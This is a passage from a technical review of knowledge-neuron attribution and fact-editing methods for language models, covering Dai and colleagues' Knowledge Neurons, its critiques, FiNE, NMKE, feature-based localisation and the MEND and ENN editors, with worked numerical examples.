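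Zeroing the neurons found under the draft's settings reduced the correct answer's probability by 37.03% for the fact in question but by only 0.39% for an unrelated fact.

A drop in probability after zeroing is less surprising than it looks, because the method chose these neurons for their effect on that same probability. The intervention is still worthwhile because gradient scores need a causal check. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the scores as a local proxy that cannot establish causal necessity, since later computation can offset a neuron's influence, and says researchers usually pair them with interventions for this reason. Doubling is a stronger test than zeroing because the scores cover only the range between zero and the normal activation, so the selection doesn't guarantee that pushing a neuron beyond that range will raise the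 probability.

When all of a fact's knowledge neurons are set to zero, the correct answer still keeps about 71% of its probability on average. Four neurons can clearly influence a fact, but most of the support for the answer must come from elsewhere in the network, such as neurons below the cut-off or the attention layers.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether knowledge neurons respond to text from outside ParaRel. They used the Bing search engine to collect 210,217 texts that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and 266,020 selected only for mentioning the subject. They hid the object in the first group and a random word in the second. The average activation of a fact's knowledge neurons was 0.485 in the first group, 0.019 in the second and −0.018 on randomly chosen prompts. For the baseline's neurons, all three averages were between 2.2 and 2.5.

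This comparison has a weakness, because the two groups differ in the hidden word as well as the text. If the fact is Ireland's capital, the hidden word is a city name in the first group but could be any word in the second. A neuron that responds whenever the model has to predict a city name would show much the same contrast, even if it had no connection to Ireland.

Some examples avoid this problem. The knowledge neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but only 1.27 on "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". Both sentences name the city and the country, but only the first states the fact. However, these sentences are extremes picked from a longer list, and a neuron that responds to the phrase "capital and largest city of" would show the same difference.

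### Rewriting the value slots

To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues first discard any of its knowledge neurons that also belong to 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. This is meant to protect those other facts. They then overwrite the value slot v of each remaining neuron:

v → v − e_old + 8 e_new

Here e_old and e_new are BERT's word embeddings for the old and new answers, each a vector of 768 numbers. With about four neurons per fact, an edit changes roughly 3,000 of the model's 110 million weights. In the draft, Dai and colleagues added the new embedding only once and reported three successful corrections instead of a success rate. One of them changed BERT's completion of "Steve Jobs works for" from "Microsoft" to "Apple".

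*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why this could work. A neuron with activation a adds a·v to the hidden state. The models studied in the paper score each word by the dot product of its embedding with the final hidden state, then convert the scores to probabilities by taking exponentials. The neuron therefore contributes a(e · v) to the score of a word with embedding e. The word becomes more probable if this contribution is positive and less probable if it is negative.

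Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 0.5, and that the two embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The edit then changes the scores as follows:

new answer: 0.5 × (8 × 1 − 0) = +4

old answer: 0.5 × (8 × 0 − 1) = −0.5

The new answer gains 4.5 points on the old one, which multiplies the ratio of its probability to the old answer's by e^4.5, or about 90. If the model gave the old answer 60% and the new one 1% before the edit, the new answer would now lead by three to two. If the new answer started at 0.1%, the old one would still lead by nearly seven to one.

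With four such neurons, the gain would be 18 points, which would multiply the ratio by more than 60 million and make almost every edit succeed. Only about a third of edits actually succeeded, so the example must leave out something important.

One simplification concerns the embeddings. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, measured the average cosine between word embeddings in BERT-base, which would be 0 if they were typically at right angles. It was 0.15. For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine c, the gain in the example becomes

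4.5 × (1 − c)

At c = 0.15, the new answer's score rises by 3.9. The old answer's score also rises, by 0.1, because the eight copies of the new embedding add back slightly more of the old answer's direction than the edit removed. The embeddings of two capital cities are probably more similar than those of two average words. At c = 0.5, the new answer would gain only 2.25 points relative to the old one, and the ratio of their probabilities would grow less than tenfold. Other cities with similar embeddings would also gain, which could help explain why some edits remove the old answer without producing the target.

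Embeddings also differ in length. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that the average length in BERT rises from 0.95 for the hundred most frequent words to 1.45 for the rarest group measured. Since the new answer's gain is proportional to the square of the length, the +4 in the example would be about +3.6 for a very common word and +8.4 for a rare one.

The path from the value slot to the final score is probably a larger omission. An edited neuron may be several blocks below the output, and every block above it transforms the hidden state further. BERT also rescales the hidden state after each layer, which limits the effect of a large addition. After the last block, as Kobayashi and colleagues describe, BERT passes the result through another weight matrix and gelu, rescales it again, then compares it with the word embeddings and adds a bias for each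 word. GPT-2 lacks this extra matrix. Writing a word's embedding into a value slot in BERT is therefore an educated guess about which direction will favour that word at the output.

A value slot affects the prediction only when its neuron is active. If other text activates the neuron, the edited slot pushes the prediction towards the new answer there too.

### A third of the edits succeed

Dai and colleagues sampled ten facts that BERT already knew for each of the 34 relations. For each fact, they chose a random target of the same type, such as another city for a city. These targets were harder to reach than the second-choice answers used to test KE and MEND. As a control, they made the same changes to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

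| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer no longer comes first (change rate) | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Target comes first (success rate) | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The control shows that location matters, since the same vectors never produced the target when applied to random neurons. But the method is unreliable for editing. The model kept the old answer in 51.5% of cases and gave neither the old answer nor the target in another 14.1%. Dai and colleagues suggest that editing more neurons would raise the success rate, but they give no results for this. The extra neurons would have lower attribution scores and could cause more side effects.

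Knowledge Neurons concludes that the edits had little negative influence on other knowledge. The perplexity figures support this only in part. Edits to knowledge neurons raised perplexity less than random edits did on prompts with the same relation, but more on prompts with other relations. The table gives only the increases, not the starting values. In the paper's separate study of erasure, BERT's perplexity on prompts with other relations started between 120 and 144, and a rise of 7.2 from that level would be 5% or 6%.

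That side effect is moderate for a single edit, but considerable if an editor has to make hundreds. The differences between the two columns are also hard to interpret, because Dai and colleagues tested about 340 edits and report no margins of error, and a few badly damaged prompts can change the average perplexity a lot. They also do not report how many other answers changed, or how often an edit worked for some wordings of a fact but not for others.

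### Erasing a whole relation

The same approach can remove information instead of replacing it. Dai and colleagues chose four relations that often involve personal information: place of birth, country of citizenship, occupation and work location. For each relation, they found the knowledge neurons of all its facts, kept those that occurred most often, and set their value slots to zero. The editing procedure, by contrast, discards neurons that many facts share.

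| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Change | Perplexity on other relations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | 120.3 → 121.6 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | 143.6 → 149.5 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | 120.1 → 125.3 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | +141.2% | 138.0 → 151.9 | +10.1% |

BERT knew very little about birthplaces even before erasure, although place of birth looks like the best result, with perplexity more than doubling on the target relation and hardly moving elsewhere. The initial perplexity of 1,450 means roughly that the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 1,450 equally likely words. In Dai and colleagues' draft, BERT named the correct birthplace in 2.62% of cases and the correct occupation in 1.09% before any erasure.

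Work location and citizenship, the two relations that BERT knew better, are a fairer test. Erasing work location had the largest effect on the targeted relation but also did the most damage to other relations. Erasing citizenship raised its perplexity by only about a third, which left it below the starting value of each of the other three relations. However, citizenship is easier to guess because the number of possible countries is limited.

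In the draft, which used a slightly different procedure, accuracy on citizenship fell from 43.33% to 26.44%, and accuracy on work location fell from 32.40% to 12.80%. A method meant to protect privacy would have to do much better, because the model still gave the correct country of citizenship for about one person in four.

### The limits of the method and its later use

Dai and colleagues present both case studies as a proof of concept and leave precise editing to future work. They also note that their prompts are all fill-in-the-blank sentences, while ordinary text often expresses a fact less directly. They leave open whether the model can use a stored fact in reasoning and how knowledge neurons interact.

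The method also assumes that each blank holds a single word, so the published version can change "Dublin" to another one-word city but cannot replace "Theresa May" with "Boris Johnson". The scoring step is easy to extend. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of integral but replaces the probability of one word with the sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. The editing step is harder, because adding a word's embedding to a value slot makes that word more likely wherever the neuron is active, but a name of several tokens needs a different token at each position.

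The search for neurons has had a longer life than the edit itself. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses Dai and colleagues' attribution method to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to make a model's answers less biased. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, trace the same sequence of scoring neurons, selecting the highest and intervening on them through studies of language, culture and bias. They apply it to seven models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters, for which they consider integrated gradients too expensive. Their score is

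a × P′(a)

which replaces the average of 20 gradients with the last one alone. A single backward pass is then enough for each example, but the score can again miss an important neuron when the probability has levelled off.

Onami and colleagues looked for neurons that matter to a whole task, such as answering legal examination questions. Zeroing the top 0.5% of neurons (about 1,300 to 9,300, depending on the model) brought accuracy close to zero in most cases, while zeroing only the top 100 had little effect. The size of the set depends on what the researcher wants to explain. A task draws on many facts and skills, so these results do not contradict Dai and colleagues' figure of four neurons per fact.

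Neurons with high attribution scores may not support the answer when they act together. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found that zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the correct answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. He leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

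## Tests of whether facts are stored in particular neurons

The Knowledge Neurons edit assumes that each fact is stored in a few feed-forward neurons of its own, which stay the same however the question is worded. If so, rewriting those neurons should change the answer to every wording and leave other facts alone. Dai and colleagues' results fit this assumption, but their search could hardly have contradicted it, because they kept only neurons that recur across wordings and tuned the filter to leave two to five per fact. Such a search might find a few shared neurons for almost anything, including things that are not facts.

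### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", in which only one determiner (this, that, these or those) agrees with the noun. They treated the determiner as the answer. For each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun, they inserted the two words into all 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons that scored highly in most of them.

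The search found a plural neuron in BERT's tenth block for every combination with "these" or "those", and a singular neuron in the eleventh block for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". It found neither neuron for combinations of the opposite number. Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several".

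Grammatical number is as well localised as a fact by the standards of Knowledge Neurons. The search kept only neurons that recurred in a minimum share of prompts, set so that two to five neurons remained. That minimum ranged from 62% to 78% for six sets of determiner sentences, and from 52% to 81% for six of the factual relations in ParaRel. Both kinds of neuron were in the topmost layers.

Editing the activations of these neurons changed word probabilities greatly but rarely changed which word ranked first. BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of pairs before the edit and in 94.8% after it. On three similar sets of sentences, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. Niu and colleagues see the same weakness in Yao and colleagues' tests of Knowledge Neurons on facts. In those tests, reliability on zsRE was 22.5% with T5-XL and 11.3% with GPT-J, and reliability on CounterFact was 47.9%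 with T5-XL and 1.7% with GPT-J.

The plural neuron does not follow the grammatical rule exactly, either. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", and is only more common before plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words appear together, and that these do not amount to knowledge. The rest of the network still determines the final choice of word, and edits do not carry over to related cases as knowledge would. When they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL write "is" after "the authors", the model still wrote "are" after "the pilots".

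Because the search also succeeds on grammar, a short list of neurons is not evidence of a stored fact. Facts could still be stored in those neurons, since a network could store facts and grammar in the same way. The low reliability on facts is also ambiguous, because Knowledge Neurons writes word embeddings into value slots, and that edit could fail even in the right place. Changing an activation directly avoids this problem, but it changed the model's choice of determiner in only about one case in twenty. Whether the surviving patterns count as "knowledge" is partly a matter of definition.

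### Different neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether a fact keeps the same neurons when the question changes. They took ParaRel's wordings of each fact, listed the high-scoring neurons for each wording separately, and calculated

consistency = (neurons on at least two lists) / (neurons on any list)

Suppose three wordings give lists of five neurons each, with one neuron on all three lists and no other overlap. The lists then contain 13 different neurons, and the score is 1/13, or about 8%.

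Facts with scores below a low threshold counted as inconsistent. Under all three attribution methods, including Dai and colleagues', 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. These shares depend on the threshold, so the scores are more informative. With Dai and colleagues' method, the published group averages imply an overall mean score of about 13% in GPT-2, 11% in LLaMA2-7b and 5% in LLaMA3-8b. The facts classified as consistent averaged only 16% to 21%.

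Low scores alone do not rule out a fixed core of neurons. Each wording adds neurons that respond to its particular words, which is why Dai and colleagues filtered them out. If eight wordings shared four neurons and each added ten of its own, the score would be 4/84, or less than 5%.

The editing test makes it unlikely that different wordings of a fact share a core set of neurons. Chen and colleagues took the neurons found for one wording and either set their value slots to zero (erasure) or rewrote the slots with word embeddings (update). If there were a shared core, it would be among these neurons, and editing them should also have affected the other wordings. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasure succeeded for 34% of the original wordings but only 4% of the others. For consistent facts, the figures were 28% and 30%.

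The table shows the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b.

| Edit | Neurons changed | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | From one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Erasure | From all wordings | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Erasure | Consistency-aware | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |
| Update | From one wording | 29% | 8% | 86% | 8% |
| Update | From all wordings | 29% | 33% | 66% | 93% |
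| Update | Consistency-aware | 29% | 29% | 80% | 14% |

Changing the neurons of every wording at once carries the edit over to rewordings, but it damages the model badly. The third option is Chen and colleagues' own. It ranks neurons by

β₁ × (mean attribution score) − β₂ × (standard deviation)

over the wordings, where β₁ and β₂ are adjustable constants. A neuron ranks highly if it matters for all wordings about equally.

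Chen and colleagues propose "query localisation", in which neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and the attention layers select which ones become active. To test whether attention does this, they weakened attention to the positions that normally receive most of it. The activations of the query's own neurons fell, while those of neurons linked to other wordings barely changed. This contrast is better evidence that attention selects neurons than the fall alone, which would be expected under almost any theory because attention brings information about the subject to the place where the model answers.

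Their improved editor only partly fits this proposal. It works by finding neurons that several wordings of a fact share, so some shared neurons must exist even for facts classed as inconsistent. The overlap seems too small to support Dai and colleagues' claim but large enough to help an editor. But reliability was still only 29% for updates, which is too low for practical use.

For a fact to be stored in particular neurons, those neurons would also have to serve mainly that fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes neurons that serve a whole relation, some of which are tied to several relations. Switching off some of these neurons improved answers about other relations. Balogh found eight neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that were each among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 prompts, whose answers included "Paris" and "Jupiter". Comparing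 different wordings of a fact cannot filter out such neurons, because they recur in every wording. This overlap may be peculiar to that layer, since Dai and colleagues found very little overlap between relations in BERT.

### Where a fact seems to be stored and where an edit works

Even if researchers could locate a fact, that might not be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined this for causal tracing, the method used to choose the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Tracing begins by adding random noise to the subject of a prompt, so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the original output of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

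tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and noise reduced this to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.47, those layers would have a tracing effect of about one half.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at several different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the target's probability, as a share of the maximum possible rise. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, layers with a larger tracing effect should have given better edits. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

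ROME's scores averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variance that the choice of layer explains presumably comes from failures in the last layer. Hase and colleagues also repeated the test with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and on other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. They tentatively suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit to one can override what others contribute.

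The study concerns whole layers and causal tracing, so it does not directly test knowledge neurons or integrated gradients. But it weakens Dai and colleagues' argument that changing the answer by changing certain neurons confirms that the fact was stored there. A successful edit shows that a location can influence the answer, but not that the fact was stored there or that an edit somewhere else would have failed. Niu and colleagues accept the tracing result but expect a better understanding of the mechanism to improve editing once that understanding covers attention as well as feed-forward layers.

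### FiNE and NMKE

Two editing methods published in 2025 again target individual neurons, with better reported locality than methods that change whole matrices. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiNE, which scores a neuron by how much its value slot, multiplied by its activation, adds directly to the score of the answer token. This calculation requires no gradients. FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact and excludes the last few layers, because edits there made the text less fluent. It then uses gradient descent to learn a vector to add to each value slot, whereas Knowledge Neurons uses fixed word embeddings.

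Pan and colleagues tested it on false facts built from Wikidata. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Method | Edit success | Success with another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1% | 23.1% | – |
| Knowledge Neurons | 17.1% | 18.1% | 82.6% |
| ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| MEMIT | 99.1% | 72.6% | 39.5% |
| FiNE | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
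| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

Knowledge Neurons scored lower than the unedited model, so its 82.6% in the last column is weak evidence of precision. FiNE has a large advantage over ROME. In one example with LLaMA-2, Pan and colleagues changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher. After the ROME edit, the model gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic, while after the FiNE edit it still gave Seattle.

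FiNE's successful edits are limited evidence about where facts are stored, because FiNE also works with randomly chosen neurons. In the last row of the table, every edit with random neurons succeeded, and FiNE preserved twice as many other facts as ROME. On LLaMA-2 and GPT-J, random neurons reached 98.9% and 85.6% edit success. But in Dai and colleagues' control, editing random neurons never produced the target, probably because the control wrote the same fixed vectors everywhere. An editor that can learn what to write can succeed with almost any neurons. Careful selection mainly helped the edit carry over to other names for the subject, where random neurons lowered success by 11 to 30 points across the three models.

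Better locality therefore seems to come mostly from changing few weights. The neurons that FiNE selects also seem more closely tied to the answer than to the fact. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is an Indian citizen, the top neurons in GPT-J promoted words such as "Delhi" and "Mumbai". Changing these neurons could affect the model's answers about other Indian citizens, but the locality test would rarely detect this, because fewer than 1% of its prompts were about a different subject from the edited fact.

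*Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents NMKE, which applies AlphaEdit's weight changes only to selected neurons. It chooses "general" neurons, which support the target on many prompts, and "specific" ones, which support it strongly on at least one. After 2,000 sequential edits on zsRE with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, NMKE had 94% reliability and 71% locality, compared with 32% and 6% for AlphaEdit. In the same test, Knowledge Neurons had 14% reliability after ten edits and 0% after 500.

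NMKE is far less selective than its description suggests. Its fixed-ratio version selects 35% of a layer's neurons as general and 25% as specific, with some overlap, which means thousands of neurons per layer. The full version uses similar proportions. Reliability stayed at 80% or more when Liu, Sun and colleagues used only one of the two types, so limiting the update may matter more than the exact choice of neurons.

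They also switched off the ten highest-scoring general neurons in LLaMA2-7B, which cut its accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%. They interpret this as evidence that a small set of neurons holds much of the model's knowledge. But the damaged model produced brackets and corrupted symbols, so it would have failed the biology questions even if its knowledge were intact.

FiNE and NMKE make a good case for editing selected neurons instead of whole matrices, but they do not restore support for the claim that each fact has a few neurons of its own.

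### Features and entities

A neuron may be the wrong unit for locating a fact. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each neuron has to help represent several. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts by rewriting the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with knowledge neurons in Google's Gemma-2 models. Removing the selected features cut the correct answer's probability by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of removing the selected neurons. Features were also easier to interpret and responded less to unrelated facts. For an erasure test, the researchers taught the models 1,500 invented private facts and then tried to remove them. Features did better than neurons on reliability (about 80% against 65%), generalisation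 (70% against 25%) and locality (70% against 20%).

The comparison gives features an advantage in some respects. The strongest features came from the hidden state after the feed-forward layer, which also contains the output of attention and all earlier layers. Features from the feed-forward activations, which are more directly comparable to neurons, had a somewhat smaller effect, though still well above that of neurons. In the erasure test, the feature method zeroed individual weights while the neuron method zeroed whole value slots, so this finer control may explain part of the gain. Features also do not exist in the model itself, and Chen and colleagues call their method of translating features into weight changes suboptimal.

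The number of neurons needed to explain a behaviour depends partly on the attribution method. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. With integrated gradients, they needed somewhat more neurons than features to account for the behaviour. That difference disappeared when they used RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when calculating gradients. About 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Some of the problems with knowledge neurons may therefore come from how researchers look for them. But 200 neurons for one grammatical pattern is far more than four per fact, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also looks for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

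The best recent evidence for single neurons that respond consistently when a prompt is reworded concerns the subjects of facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched for neurons that respond to one person or place across prompts about different attributes. For 99% of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers, far below the layers where Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

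Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. Yona and colleagues also replaced each entity's name with a placeholder and activated that entity's neuron there. They tried this on 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may inflate the result, and the effects were weaker in the six other models they tested.

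These neurons appear to identify the subject of a question, which the model then uses to recall many different facts. Permanently rewriting the Obama neuron would therefore be a poor way to change his birthplace, because it could also change what the model says about his wife or career.

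## MEND: a trained network that reshapes the fine-tuning gradient

FiNE succeeded even with random neurons, which suggests that the weight change matters at least as much as its location. MEND (Model Editor Networks using Gradient Decomposition), by Mitchell and colleagues, edits a fact without searching for the neurons behind it. A small trained network, the editor, takes the gradient from one step of fine-tuning on the edit and turns it into a different weight change. The gradient contains no information about rewordings or unrelated questions, so the editor has to learn about these from many sample edits.

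### From d² numbers to 2d

The obvious design would feed the whole gradient into the editor. For a weight matrix with d rows and d columns, the gradient has d² numbers. A linear map, about the simplest network possible, needs one parameter for every combination of an input and an output number. Even if its output is only a rank-one change, which takes 2d numbers, it needs

d² × 2d = 2d³

parameters. At d = 10,000 this comes to 2 trillion parameters for editing a single matrix, or about 180 times as many as in the whole of T5-XXL.

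MEND avoids this because the gradient for one example has a much simpler structure than its size suggests. Suppose that a layer turns an input vector u into the output Wu. (Vectors are columns here, so W is the transpose of the matrices in the earlier feed-forward formula.) Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to this output, so that δᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as output i grows. The weight in row i and column j multiplies input uⱼ and contributes to output i. Increasing it by a tiny amount ε therefore raises output i by εuⱼ, and the loss by εδᵢuⱼ. The gradient for this weight is δᵢuⱼ, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product

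∇W = δuᵀ

The two vectors contain all the information in the full matrix. At d = 10,000 they hold 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million, and ordinary training software already computes both. The editor only has to map the pair (u, δ) to a new pair (ũ, δ̃). A linear map for this needs (2d)² = 4d² parameters, or 400 million at the same width, and MEND reduces that number further.

Each token in a text has its own u and δ, so the gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds the resulting outer products, so an edit can have a rank greater than one, although later papers often describe the gradient as rank-one.

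### The two factors in a feed-forward layer

For the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, u is the list of neuron activations a₁, a₂, … aₘ. One step of fine-tuning with step size α changes the value slot of neuron i as follows:

vᵢ → vᵢ − α aᵢ δ

At each position in the text, fine-tuning thus adds the same vector δ to every value slot, in proportion to the neuron's activation aᵢ. Knowledge Neurons instead adds a fixed combination of word embeddings to about four slots. MEND replaces aᵢ with ũᵢ and δ with δ̃, so training can adjust both how much the edit changes each slot and which vector it adds.

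*Backward Lens* (2024) translates these factors into words by comparing them with the model's vocabulary. In its example, the prompt is "Lionel Messi plays for" and the target is "Paris". The gradient of the layer's first matrix contains the layer's input, which here corresponds to the token "team". The gradient of the second matrix moves the layer's output towards the embedding of the target. The paper calls this mechanism "imprint and shift". Roughly, u determines which inputs the edit affects and δ determines how their outputs change. This suggests how fine-tuning can spill over, since questions about other footballers may well produce a similar input.

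### A worked example of locality

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and an edit with u = (1, 2) and δ = (0.5, −1). After a step against the raw gradient, the layer's output for any input v changes by

−α δ (u · v)

For the edit input, u · u = 5. An unrelated question with the layer input v = (0, 1) has u · v = 2, so its output moves in the same direction, 40% as far. A smaller step would reduce both changes by the same factor and leave the ratio at 40%.

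Suppose the editor keeps δ but replaces u with ũ = (1, 0). Then ũ · v = 0, so the output for the unrelated question does not change. For the edit input, ũ · u = 1, so a step five times as large restores the full effect. The table adds a rewording with the input (1, 1.5) and gives each change as a multiple of −αδ, where α is the original step size.

| Layer input | Raw gradient | Reshaped, with a fivefold step |
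|---|---|---|
| Edit input (1, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Rewording (1, 1.5) | 4 | 5 |
| Unrelated question (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

A real editor doesn't have access to the unrelated questions when it makes the edit, so it has to rely on regularities from its training, such as directions that many inputs share. No ũ can be at right angles to the inputs of every possible question, so the editor can at best keep the average disturbance low. For the same purpose, ROME uses a formula that gives less weight to directions common among a layer's inputs.

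Questions close to the edit are the hardest to protect. In their conference slides, Mitchell and colleagues place "Who is the UK deputy PM?" just outside the set of inputs that an edit to the prime minister should affect. If this question's layer input were (1, 1.9), the reshaped edit would change the layer's output as much for the question as for the edit input. The raw gradient would change the output for the question slightly less.

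### The editor's equations

For each weight matrix and each token position, MEND joins u and δ into a single vector z, after a normalisation described below. The editor then computes

h = z + σ(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁z + b) + o₁)

(ũ, δ̃) = h + σ(s₂ ⊙ (U₂V₂h) + o₂)

Here σ is a nonlinear function with σ(0) = 0, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. U₁ and U₂ are tall, narrow matrices, and V₁ and V₂ are short, wide ones. If their narrow side is r, each product UV needs only 4dr parameters. With d = 10,000 and r = 1,000, for example, that is 40 million instead of 400 million. The weight change is

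W → W − α δ̃ũᵀ

summed over token positions. The step size α is also learned, separately for each matrix.

Each equation adds a correction to its input. U₁, U₂, b, o₁ and o₂ all start at zero, so the corrections are initially zero and the editor outputs z unchanged. Training therefore begins with something close to an ordinary fine-tuning step, which already moves the model towards the target, rather than with a random weight change.

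MEND normalises u and δ because their entries can differ by several orders of magnitude. It shifts and rescales each entry to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training edits. Since z contains these normalised values, the starting point is not exactly the raw gradient. Subtracting the mean may also help locality, because it removes whatever the layer's inputs have in common. If the average input in the worked example were (0, 1.5), subtracting it would turn u into (1, 0.5), and the unrelated question would receive 25% of the edit's effect instead of 40%, before any training.

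Matrices of the same shape share U, V and b, but each matrix has its own scales s and offsets o. In GPT-style models, MEND edits both feed-forward matrices in the last three blocks. These six matrices have two shapes, so MEND needs only two sets of shared parameters. Mitchell and colleagues also tried editing the attention matrices in the same blocks, generally with worse results.

### How the editor is trained

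Each training example has four parts: an edit input, its target, a rewording and an unrelated input. The slides by Mitchell and colleagues go through one training step with the question about the British prime minister:

1. Calculate the fine-tuning gradient for "Who is the UK PM?" with the target "Boris Johnson", keeping u and δ for each matrix.
2. Run the editor on these pairs and apply its weight change to a copy of the model.
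3. Give the edited copy the rewording "The prime minister of the UK is currently who?" and measure how far it is from answering "Boris Johnson".
4. Give both versions of the model the question "What team does Messi play for?" and measure how much their predictions differ.
5. Adjust the editor to reduce both quantities, and discard the edited copy.

Steps 3 and 4 each have a loss. If p is the original model and p\* the edited one, with target y, rewording x′ and unrelated input x_loc,

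L_edit = −log p\*(y | x′)

L_loc = KL( p(· | x_loc) ‖ p\*(· | x_loc) )

total loss = 0.1 × L_edit + 1 × L_loc

The weights 0.1 and 1 determine how large a side effect can offset a successful edit in the total loss. Raising the target's probability on the rewording from 2% to 90% lowers L_edit by 3.8 and the total by 0.38. If the original model were certain of a one-word answer about Messi, the edited model could lower that answer's probability to 68% before the total loss returned to its starting value. That is a fairly large drop to allow on a single example, although training averages over many.

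Because the locality loss compares the edited model with the original, it also protects the original model's mistakes, which drawdown ignores.

Training the editor leaves the original model's weights unchanged and treats u and δ as constants, so it does not require gradients of gradients, which saves a lot of memory. Mitchell and colleagues could train an editor on one graphics processor in less than a day, even for a model with more than 10 billion parameters. After training, each edit takes one gradient calculation and one pass through the editor. The editor works only for the model it was trained with.

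The examples also limit what the editor can learn, since random questions about footballers do little to teach it to leave answers about the deputy prime minister unchanged. According to Mitchell's guide to the code, the source of unrelated inputs depends on the model. By default they come from Natural Questions or from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but BART-base and distilGPT-2 need a different setting because of how they were trained. This makes drawdown hard to compare between models.

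### ENN, an older way to train for editing

MEND's two losses closely resemble those in an earlier method. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, also trained for reliable and local edits, but they trained the model itself rather than a separate editor. In their method, known as ENN, an edit is ordinary gradient descent that stops as soon as the model prefers the target. The special part comes earlier, when the model trains on

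L_base + c_edit × L_edit + c_loc × L_loc

L_base is the usual loss for the model's task. L_edit is positive if the edit does not succeed within a set number of steps, and L_loc is the KL divergence between predictions before and after the edit. So training searches for weights from which a few steps of gradient descent will do little harm.

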